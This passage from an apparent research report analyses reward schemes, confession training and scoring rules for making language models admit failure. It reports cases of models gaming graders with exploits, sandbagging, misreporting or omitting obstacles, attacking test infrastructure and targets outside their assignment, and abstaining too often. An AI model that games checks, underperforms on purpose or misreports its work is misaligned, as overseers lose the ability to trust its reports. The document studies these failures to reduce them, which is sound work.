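An admission reward of 0.3 would be enough to fix this, unless the model could use an exploit, a trick that passes the tests without doing the task. If the exploit works 90% of the time, an admission has to earn more than 0.9. Suppose the designer sets the reward at 0.91 and the tests catch all honest mistakes. The model then scores higher on average by admitting failure on every task where its chance of succeeding honestly is below 0.91, so the scoring rule no longer encourages it to attempt most solvable tasks.

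On a solvable task with q = 0.6, an honest attempt earns 0.6 and the exploit earns 0.9. The exploit is the best choice if an admission earns less than 0.9, and admitting failure is best if it earns more. Changing the admission reward, including reducing it, can't make the honest attempt best, because it doesn't change the gap between the honest attempt and the exploit (own derivation).

Scoring can therefore compensate for a lenient grader, but it can't make honest work score higher than an exploit that the grader never recognizes. Even occasional detection helps, because the designer can penalize detected exploits heavily. Suppose an audit catches 20% of exploits and each one caught scores −2. The exploit's expected reward falls from 0.9 to 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.32. An admission reward of 0.4 now beats it, and the model still has a reason to make an honest attempt whenever q is above 0.4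 (own arithmetic). The audit also has to be updated during training, because training will favor the exploits that the audit misses.

### Rewarding an admission according to whether the task is possible

So far, an admission of failure has received the same score on every task. A designer who deliberately builds an impossible task can improve on this by giving an admission full marks on that task, where it is the correct response, and no marks on solvable tasks. The designer also knows that any claim of success on the impossible task is false, and can score it 0 without running a test.

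The table compares this with a flat reward of 0.5 for any admission. On the solvable task, the model has q = 0.6 and the tests pass 20% of wrong answers, so the expected reward for an attempt is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 (my calculation).

| | Solvable task | Unsolvable task |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reward: attempt | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Flat reward: admit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward by solvability: attempt | 0.68 | 0 |
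| Reward by solvability: admit | 0 | 1 |

Both schemes favor the right response in each column, but a 90% exploit undermines only the flat one, where its reward of 0.9 exceeds the 0.5 for an admission on either kind of task. When the reward depends on solvability, the exploit earns 0 on the unsolvable task and an admission earns 1. The model also keeps its full incentive to attempt solvable tasks, although the exploit still earns a higher reward there than honest work.

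A reward that depends on solvability also gives a model little for always admitting failure. If one task in ten is impossible, always admitting failure earns 0.1 on average, while always attempting earns 0.61. With the flat reward, always admitting failure earns 0.5 regardless of how many tasks are impossible. When the model can't distinguish impossible tasks from solvable ones, admitting failure earns more on average than attempting if the probability that the task is impossible is above 0.68/1.68, or about 40% (own derivation).

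The scheme fails on tasks that are solvable but too hard for the model. An admission earns 0 on these tasks and a bluff earns 0.2, so the model learns to admit that a task is impossible but not that it has failed at a possible one. The designer can fix this by giving a smaller reward for admissions on solvable tasks, as long as it is more than e. If an admission earns 0.3 on a solvable task and 1 on an impossible one, the model should answer a solvable task when q is above 0.1/0.8, or 0.125 (own derivation). The smaller reward preserves most of the incentive to try, but the scheme still depends on a grader that bluffs rarely fool.

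Shi and colleagues used a reward of this kind for their unanswerable mathematics problems, and the refusals carried over to other kinds of question. But designers usually have to make impossible tasks by altering possible ones, so a model could learn to recognize the alterations and admit failure only when it finds them.

### What developers have disclosed

When training GPT-5, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed network or hardware access that the model did not have, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled tools such as web browsing or made them return error codes. It also deleted essential parts of requests, such as the image that a question was about. Earlier models had invented answers in these situations. OpenAI notes that models may learn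 to trick fallible graders because doing so successfully earns a high reward.

OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, with its predecessor o3.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive responses about missing images | 9% | 87% |
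| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 53% | 44% |

The improvement was smallest on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, so the habit may have spread only partly beyond the situations that OpenAI trained on. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. OpenAI's description of the training also omits the reward values. The reward for admitting failure on a feasible task would show how strongly the training discouraged giving up too early.

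OpenAI later ran the same deception tests on GPT-5.4 and added others, including one that checks whether the model asks the user for unnecessary confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses the hardest problems, some perhaps impossible, from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a model could steal it instead of solving the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

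OpenAI did not train Astra on planted flags like these, but it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. That makes exploits in general less rewarding, much as the audit does in the example above. The result doesn't show that Astra would always stay within bounds. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

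A model that leaves an exploit alone may still not report its failure honestly, so OpenAI tested honest reporting separately. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

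Astra's reasoning on the ExploitGym problems supports the worry about artificial tasks. OpenAI found that the model often reasoned about how the test worked, mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible. If a model can recognize such tasks, its honesty on them is weaker evidence of what it will do when a real tool breaks.

Anthropic has also tested its models on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% without the prompt and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, the prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

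A grader can also misjudge the admission itself. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some AI safety research, citing invented obstacles and abandoning approaches that worked. OpenAI found that a grader had preferred a hidden refusal to an open one, but it found no evidence that the model had set out to sabotage the research. The formula with e and d leaves out this kind of error because it assumes that every admission is genuine and earns its full reward. If a grader accepts any stated obstacle, a model can earn that reward by inventing an obstacle.

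### Scoring a confession separately from the answer

All the rewards so far make the model choose between claiming success and admitting failure. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes a separate reward for an honest report that the model writes after its answer. The answer earns its usual reward, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A system message then prompts the model to confess by listing the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assessing whether it followed each one, and describing any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. Another model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

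Barak and colleagues, who worked on the method, explain why this can make honesty the better strategy even if both graders are fallible. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of passing with an exploit, it does better to use the exploit. If a confession denying the exploit would then fool the second grader half the time, the model still does better to admit the exploit, as long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time.

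If the grader accepts true confessions 90% of the time, the model earns an average of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 by confessing and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 by denying. If the exploit works 90% of the time, the model earns 1.8 by confessing and 1.4 by denying, so confessing still earns 0.4 more (own arithmetic). The exploit's success rate doesn't affect this difference because the model keeps the reward for its answer either way. With a single reward, admitting failure had to earn more than the exploit would.

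Barak and colleagues expect a true confession to be easier to get accepted than a false one. A model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible one. The word-count experiment supports this. The same weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. As it got worse at catching violations in the answers, the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

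OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on several tests designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, the miss rate among violations is higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in a quarter of its responses, it would have left nearly 18% of its violations unconfessed (own arithmetic).

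In a later comparison with a somewhat improved training run, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to say that its bad behavior had violated an objective. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which measured deliberate underperformance. In most of the misses on that test, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored above 50%.

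Separating the rewards removes the penalty for admitting failure only while nothing else punishes a confession. If a developer later used confessions to lower the rewards for the answers they describe, the model would again have a reason to keep quiet (own remark). The second grader also has to accept true confessions more often than false denials, which is harder when the misconduct is subtle. If it misses a well-hidden exploit 99% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of true confessions, denial earns an average reward of 0.99 and confession 0.95 (own arithmetic). OpenAI found that most missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake, not because it was trying to mislead. A model that wrongly believes its patch works won't know it has anything to confess, so the method still needs a good estimate of q.

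Confessions also leave the incentive to cheat in place, because the model still gets a higher reward for using the exploit. The person who asked still receives the bad answer unless someone requests the confession and acts on it. OpenAI presents the method as a way to monitor models, and describes its experiments as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. The second grader doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule, so developers could add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as specially built impossible ones. But the fixed format limits what a confession can reveal, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the problems its developers ask about while leaving out those they did not think of.

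## Training with a fixed reward for abstaining

The simplest way to train with a three-way reward is to fix the three values in advance and use them for every question. Several groups have done this with open models, and their results let us check how closely a model's behaviour follows the threshold its rewards imply.

### From three values to a training step

The prompt allows the model to answer "I don't know". The model writes several responses, and a grader, either a program or another language model, classifies each as correct, wrong or an abstention. Each category has its own reward. As with binary reward, the update then favours responses that score above their group's average.

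Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions. With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the average is −1/8. Subtracting the average gives a correct answer +9/8, an abstention +1/8 and a wrong answer −7/8, so the training step makes the model more likely to abstain on that question. With three correct answers and two wrong ones, the average is +1/8 and an abstention gets −1/8, so the step makes abstaining less likely (own arithmetic).

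More generally, an abstention gets a positive advantage when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below the threshold t = λ/(1 + λ) (own derivation). GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which changes its size but not its sign. The model never has to report q, because the other responses in the group give a rough estimate of it.

This only works if the group contains both attempts and abstentions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that if every response is an attempt, a larger penalty for errors lowers all the rewards by the same amount on their scale, and subtracting the average cancels the change. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to do so through the penalty.

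### TruthRL: one penalty, several factual tests

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above 0.5. A language model graded the answers. In the main setting, the prompt also included retrieved documents. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, with abstention rates calculated from the other two columns.

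| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Supervised, reference answers | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

For the third row, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was correct. Their binary reward gave −1 to errors and abstentions alike, so its threshold was 0.

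Compared with binary training, the three-way reward lowered the error rate by 20.1 points and the share of correct answers by 3.7 points. This suggests that about 16% of the answers the model gave up would have been right, well below the 50% above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining (own arithmetic). The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two models differed only in which questions they answered.

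Three-way training reduced correct answers more when the models had to answer from memory. On average across CRAG and three other factual tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 28.6% correct and 70.6% wrong answers after binary training. After three-way training, it gave 18.6% correct and 12.9% wrong answers and abstained on more than two-thirds of the questions. It had answered 22.7% correctly before any training, so in this case three-way training left it with fewer correct answers than it started with.

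The threshold transferred imperfectly to harder questions. On MuSiQue, which requires a model to combine several facts, the Llama model with retrieved documents answered 15.0% of questions correctly and 15.9% incorrectly, so it would have scored slightly better by always abstaining. But on GSM8K, its errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly, although training included no mathematics.

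Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, again on CRAG with the Llama model.

| Abstention reward | Threshold t | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that an abstention reward of 0 is best, but their main measure is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That measure has a threshold of 0.5, so it favours the model trained with a reward of 0, which has the same threshold. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores highest, at 0.03 per question, and the one trained with a reward of 0 scores −0.02 (own arithmetic).

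The last step in the table fits the theory well. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.75 made the model withhold 9.7 points of answers, 63% of which were correct. A model that followed both thresholds exactly would withhold answers with q between 0.5 and 0.75.

Wei and colleagues tried a more elaborate reward that gave full marks for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but the share of correct minus wrong answers fell from 37.2% to 32.7%. They attribute the drop to labels that stay fixed while the questions the model can answer change during training. The plain three-way reward avoids this problem because each new group of answers shows how often the model currently succeeds.

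The grader mattered more than the reward's design. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a rule-based program, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and essentially none correctly, and abstained on the rest. A program that rejects valid answers because of their wording raises the effective threshold for answering. At λ = 1, if it rejects more than half of them, abstaining is the best choice on every question (own derivation).

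### Reinforced Hesitation: one model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each of several error penalties, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

The first task was a set of 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, Qwen3-1.7B solved about 84% of test puzzles and got nearly all the rest wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. It abstained on roughly 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 20, which requires 95% confidence to answer, it abstained on every puzzle.

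They repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and with Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, the medical exam questions that Jha and colleagues also used. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and errors.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | MATH, 4B model | MedMCQA, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 0.1 / 11.4 | 50.1 / 0.0 / 49.9 |
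| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 31.9 / 46.2 / 21.9 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 8.2 / 6.1 | 15.9 / 78.9 / 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 13.0 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 92.8 / 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 34.4 / 2.8 | abstained on 99.6% |

In both columns, each model's answers are right more often than its threshold requires, except for the last medical model, which rarely answers. This is a weak test, because a model that answers only when q is above t should have an average well above t. A better test uses the answers that disappear from one row to the next. If the models in both rows follow their thresholds, the share of those answers that were correct should lie between the two thresholds.

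| Change in threshold | Correct among answers given up, MATH | Correct among answers given up, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 14% | 39% |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 90% | 49% |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 83% | 69% |
| 0.83 to 0.91 | 88% | – |

By this report's own calculation, the medical models come close to the predicted ranges. On MATH, the first penalty removed mostly wrong answers, while later increases removed mostly correct ones. The 90% figure is based on a difference of only two points in coverage, so it may be noise. But the choice between λ = 1, 2 and 5 clearly made little difference on MATH. When the scoring deducted 5 points per error, the model trained with λ = 2 scored 0.571 and the one trained with λ = 5 scored 0.561.

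A high penalty can also make a model refuse puzzles that it could solve. On one puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved every time, the λ = 10 model never gave a wrong answer but abstained in 72% of its attempts. The λ = 10 model also always abstained on two puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved 86% and 88% of the time, but abstaining was appropriate there because both rates are below the 0.91 threshold for answering.

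### Passing a question from one model to the next

Mohamadi, Wang and Li also combined the models in a cascade. Each question goes first to the λ = 10 model, which is the most cautious. If it abstains, the question goes to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to λ = 0. The first answer given is final.

On MATH, the full cascade got 90.0% correct using an average of 1.58 model calls per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1% correct, with about ten times as many calls. The cascade therefore saves computation but does not improve accuracy over the 16-answer vote.

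Ending the cascade with the λ = 0 model also removes nearly all the admissions of failure. Without that model, the cascade gets 88.5% correct, abstains on 4.6% and makes 6.9% errors. Adding it turns 4.5 percentage points of abstentions into 1.4 points of correct answers and 3.1 points of errors (own arithmetic). Someone who wants honest admissions would do better to leave out the last model and pass the questions the cascade abstains on to a person.

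Asking the same model again can work too. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% when it could try up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Its abstention rate fell to 0.5%, leaving about 7% errors. Most of the new answers were right, so many of the original abstentions probably came from one unsuccessful attempt at a puzzle the model could solve.

### Varying the abstention reward, with and without preparation

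Jha and colleagues kept the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. These are their results on MedMCQA, again as percentages of correct answers, abstentions and errors.

| Abstention reward | Threshold t | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
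| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% when the threshold rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Its accuracy without abstaining is about 47%, which lies between the two thresholds. A model that could not tell its good answers from its bad ones would have the same q for every question, so its best policy would switch from always answering to always abstaining once the threshold passed its accuracy. Granite comes close to this, but it can still distinguish some good answers from bad ones, since 71% of the answers it still gives at t = 0.5 are correct (own arithmetic). Qwen changes more gradually. The test set has only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

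On MATH, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain. With an abstention reward of −0.25, its accuracy rose from 50% to 66%, but it never answered "I don't know". Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention (own arithmetic). The algorithm therefore had almost nothing to reinforce.

Jha and colleagues therefore tried preparing the model with supervised training. In one version, they replaced the answers to a random 30% of the training questions with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model answered 35% of the MATH problems correctly, abstained on 39% and got 26% wrong. They compare this result favourably with the untrained model's. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, the preparation lowered the share of wrong answers by 8 percentage points and the share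 of correct answers by 31 (own arithmetic), and the model was right less often even on the problems it answered.

A model trained on random labels learns to abstain but not when to do so. On MedMCQA, the prepared Granite model abstained on 21% of questions at a reward of −0.25 and 73% at a reward of 0, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 48 to 49% (own arithmetic), as it would if the model had chosen which questions to answer at random.

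Choosing the labels according to the model's own mistakes gave worse results on MATH, though it should work better. The model answered 21.3% of questions correctly, abstained on 44.4% and got 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the large share of "I don't know" labels, which left the model abstaining on about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began. They suggest using fewer such labels, but neither kind of preparation has yet solved the problem it was meant to solve.

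### Training the model or selecting its answers

A developer could also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. Under their scoring rule, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and an abstention earns 0.

For the first approach, the researchers trained the model with four variants of reinforcement learning. Three adjusted the penalty for an error to a threshold stated in the prompt, and the fourth kept it fixed at 0.75. For the second, they sampled answers from the original model, recorded which were correct, and trained a copy of the model to predict correctness from the question and answer. This selector releases an answer only if its estimate is above the threshold. They also tried an alternative that takes less compute,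 in which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the result on 500 other questions.

They trained each reinforcement-learning variant and the selector three times. The table averages the runs over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| Method | Answered, TriviaQA | Wrong among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
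| RL, fixed error cost | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| RL, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the self-check and made fewer errors on them, an advantage that appeared in all three runs. Results for the variants of reinforcement learning varied so much from run to run that Terven and colleagues could not establish which was better. On NQ-Open, a dataset that none of the methods had trained on, every method did worse than always abstaining.

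This does not show that selection is better in general. Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. The grader also required an exact match with a reference answer. A partial human review found that 40 of 62 responses marked wrong were correct, although the sample was not designed to estimate an overall error rate. Wei and colleagues' experience with a rule-based grader suggests that such mistakes can train a model to be too cautious. An earlier experiment by Terven and colleagues also found a clear benefit over binary training, with a gain of 0.167 points per question on TriviaQA for the same 14B model.

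Selection took less time than reinforcement learning. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, while the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, plus less than two hours to prepare the answers. A developer can also change the selector's threshold later without retraining it. However, a selector can only withhold answers, while reinforcement learning can also improve them. On CRAG, for example, the Llama model gave more correct answers after three-way training than before it.

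### Abstaining part-way through the reasoning

A selector must wait for the whole response. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model stop in the middle of its reasoning. It uses the 1/t/0 scale, which gives 1 for a correct answer, a fixed reward t for stopping and 0 for an error. After every token (a word or part of a word), the system estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, and it abstains if the estimate is below t.

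With perfect estimates, this rule provably never has a lower expected reward than finishing every response or applying the same threshold before the reasoning starts. It can do worse than waiting until a fixed later point to decide, because a response that is going badly may recover.

The rule compares stopping now with never stopping, so it leaves out the option of stopping later. In the earlier example, where work has a 50% chance of producing a verifiable solution, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.6 before the work. With a stopping reward of 0.75, a model following the rule stops at once, although working first and abstaining only on failure would earn 0.875 on average (own derivation).

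Davidov and colleagues collected finished responses from language models, labelled each as correct or wrong, and trained a small network to predict the label from the model's internal activations at every position. They did not retrain the language models. They tested the network on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of much harder competition problems.

| OlympiadBench, abstaining on 90% | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
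|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstaining | 16% | 43% |
| Accuracy on answered problems, best other method | 34% | 75% |
| Accuracy on answered problems, stopping part-way | 64% | 91% |

The system answered very few of the problems, so Phi-3 gave correct answers to about 6% of all problems, down from 16%, and Qwen to about 9%, down from 43% (my calculation). On average, the system stopped within the first half of the response. At this abstention rate, it saved 92 to 95% as many tokens as a method that decides whether to abstain before the model starts writing. A network trained on one dataset also worked on the other.

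In these tests, Davidov and colleagues set the cut-off to reach a chosen abstention rate, which only requires the network to rank responses correctly. A developer who wants to base the stopping reward on the real value of an admission also needs accurate probabilities, and the researchers found that the network's probabilities could be more accurate.

### Costs, model sizes and missing tasks

Even at the same penalty, the number of errors avoided per correct answer lost varies widely. With λ = 1, training avoided about 6 errors for each correct answer lost relative to binary training on MATH, 5 on CRAG with retrieved documents, and 1.5 on MedMCQA (own arithmetic). The small medical model was right only half the time and was worse at separating its good answers from its bad ones, so it had to give up many correct answers to avoid errors. Three-way rewards reduce errors in all three cases,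 but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how well the model can make that separation.

Most of the trained models have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also trained larger models and found smaller gains. Averaged over their four factual tests, the error rate of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its rate of correct answers stayed at about 51%. The error rate of the 8B Llama model fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. None of these experiments used a current frontier model.

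The abstention experiments also leave out coding and agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions before reporting its result. Apart from a test by Davidov and colleagues on avoiding toxic text, they use factual questions, exam questions, puzzles or mathematics problems with a short final answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li limited responses to 4,096 tokens, Jha and colleagues to 1,024, and Terven and colleagues to 32. The closest evidence on coding comes from OpenAI, which trained GPT-5 on infeasible tasks but has not published the reward values.

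Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to stop trying, and the models showed signs of doing so even on the puzzles. In a sample of 44 abstentions from the Reinforced Hesitation models, 59% referred to effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Another 23% said the puzzle was too hard. The prompt had told the models to abstain if they could not reach a clear answer within about 4,000 tokens, so some of this language was expected. But in one example, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model and gave up one step before the solution.

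## Asking for a confidence report and scoring it properly

A fixed reward for abstaining builds one threshold into the model. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a separate model for each error penalty, and a user who needs a different penalty gets a model that abstains too often or too rarely. The model can instead answer every question and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates q. Each user then accepts the answer if c is above their own threshold t, and otherwise treats the response as an admission of failure. This lets a student with t = 0.5 and a doctor with t = 0.99 use the same model.

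A reported confidence also preserves information that is lost when the model only chooses between answering and abstaining. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers at both q = 0.55 and q = 0.99, although the user might want to check the first answer and not the second. A grader can also mark an answer given with a low c, whereas an abstention hides the model's answer, so nobody can tell whether the model was right to withhold it (own remark).

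Another way to serve users with different thresholds is to state t in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this first in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct the matching penalty, and scored the response accordingly. In these preliminary runs, the model's refusal rate barely changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. They attributed this to the noise that the changing thresholds added to training, and turned to confidence reports.

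### When honesty is the best report

A scoring rule for confidence reports consists of two functions. The model receives f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong, so a report of c has an expected score of

q f(c) + (1 − q) g(c).

The rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than c = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea back to at least Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed these rules into a general way of assessing probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

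Binary grading is proper, but not strictly proper. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one whatever confidence the model reports, so reporting confidence honestly doesn't change the score.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*. For a single answer, it gives −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. The expected score is

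−q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = −(c − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the model loses the square of the distance when it moves c away from q.

The logarithmic score gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The slope of its expected value with respect to c is q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c). This is positive when c is below q, zero at c = q and negative when c is above q, so the best report is again q.

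The table shows the expected scores of three reports when q = 0.6 (my calculations). The spherical score, another strictly proper rule, gives c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a right answer and (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a wrong one. The linear score gives c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one.

| Rule | Report 0.3 | Report 0.6 | Report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.330 | −0.240 | −0.330 |
| Logarithmic | −0.865 | −0.673 | −0.984 |
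| Spherical | 0.604 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Linear | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The honest report wins under the first three rules. Under the linear score, the exaggerated report of 0.9 wins.

A strictly proper rule also rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose q is 0.9 on half of a model's questions and 0.1 on the other half. If the model reports 0.5 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers are right, but its average Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 0.9 on the first half and 0.1 on the second, it is just as well calibrated and averages −0.09 (own arithmetic). Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of forecasts "sharpness" and describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

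*The geometry of proper scoring rules* notes that multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report. A designer can therefore add a point to the Brier score for every correct answer, and c = q remains the best report. The added point matters because the model chooses the answer it then rates. Without a reward for being right, it could score well by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them.

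Rescaling a score by an amount that depends on the results is riskier. Meteorologists often use a "skill score", which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is similar, since that also depends on how the group's answers turned out (own remark). The division may help explain why Bereket and Leskovec's model became overconfident under a proper reward but stayed calibrated without it.

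### Why a linear score pushes reports to 0 or 1

Earning c for a right answer and losing c for a wrong one looks like a fair bet, with the model choosing its own stake. The expected score is

qc − (1 − q)c = (2q − 1)c,

which is a straight line in c. If q is above 0.5, the line slopes upward and the best report is 1. If q is below 0.5, the best report is 0. A model with q = 0.51 should claim certainty, and so should one with q = 0.99. The reports then carry no more information than a three-way reward with λ = 1, under which the model answers above 0.5 and abstains below it (own derivation).

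Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same fault in forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, where the linear score is the probability density that the forecast placed on the observed value. They call this rule intuitively appealing but improper, because it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they consider most likely.

Scoring a report by its distance from the outcome, |c − 1| for a right answer and |c − 0| for a wrong one, has the same problem, because the expected distance is also linear in c. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which penalizes the distance between the report and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The smoothing probably reduces the problem, because the report that minimizes the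 expected distance is the median of the target, which is 0 or 1 for a single mark but close to q for an average over many attempts (own remark).

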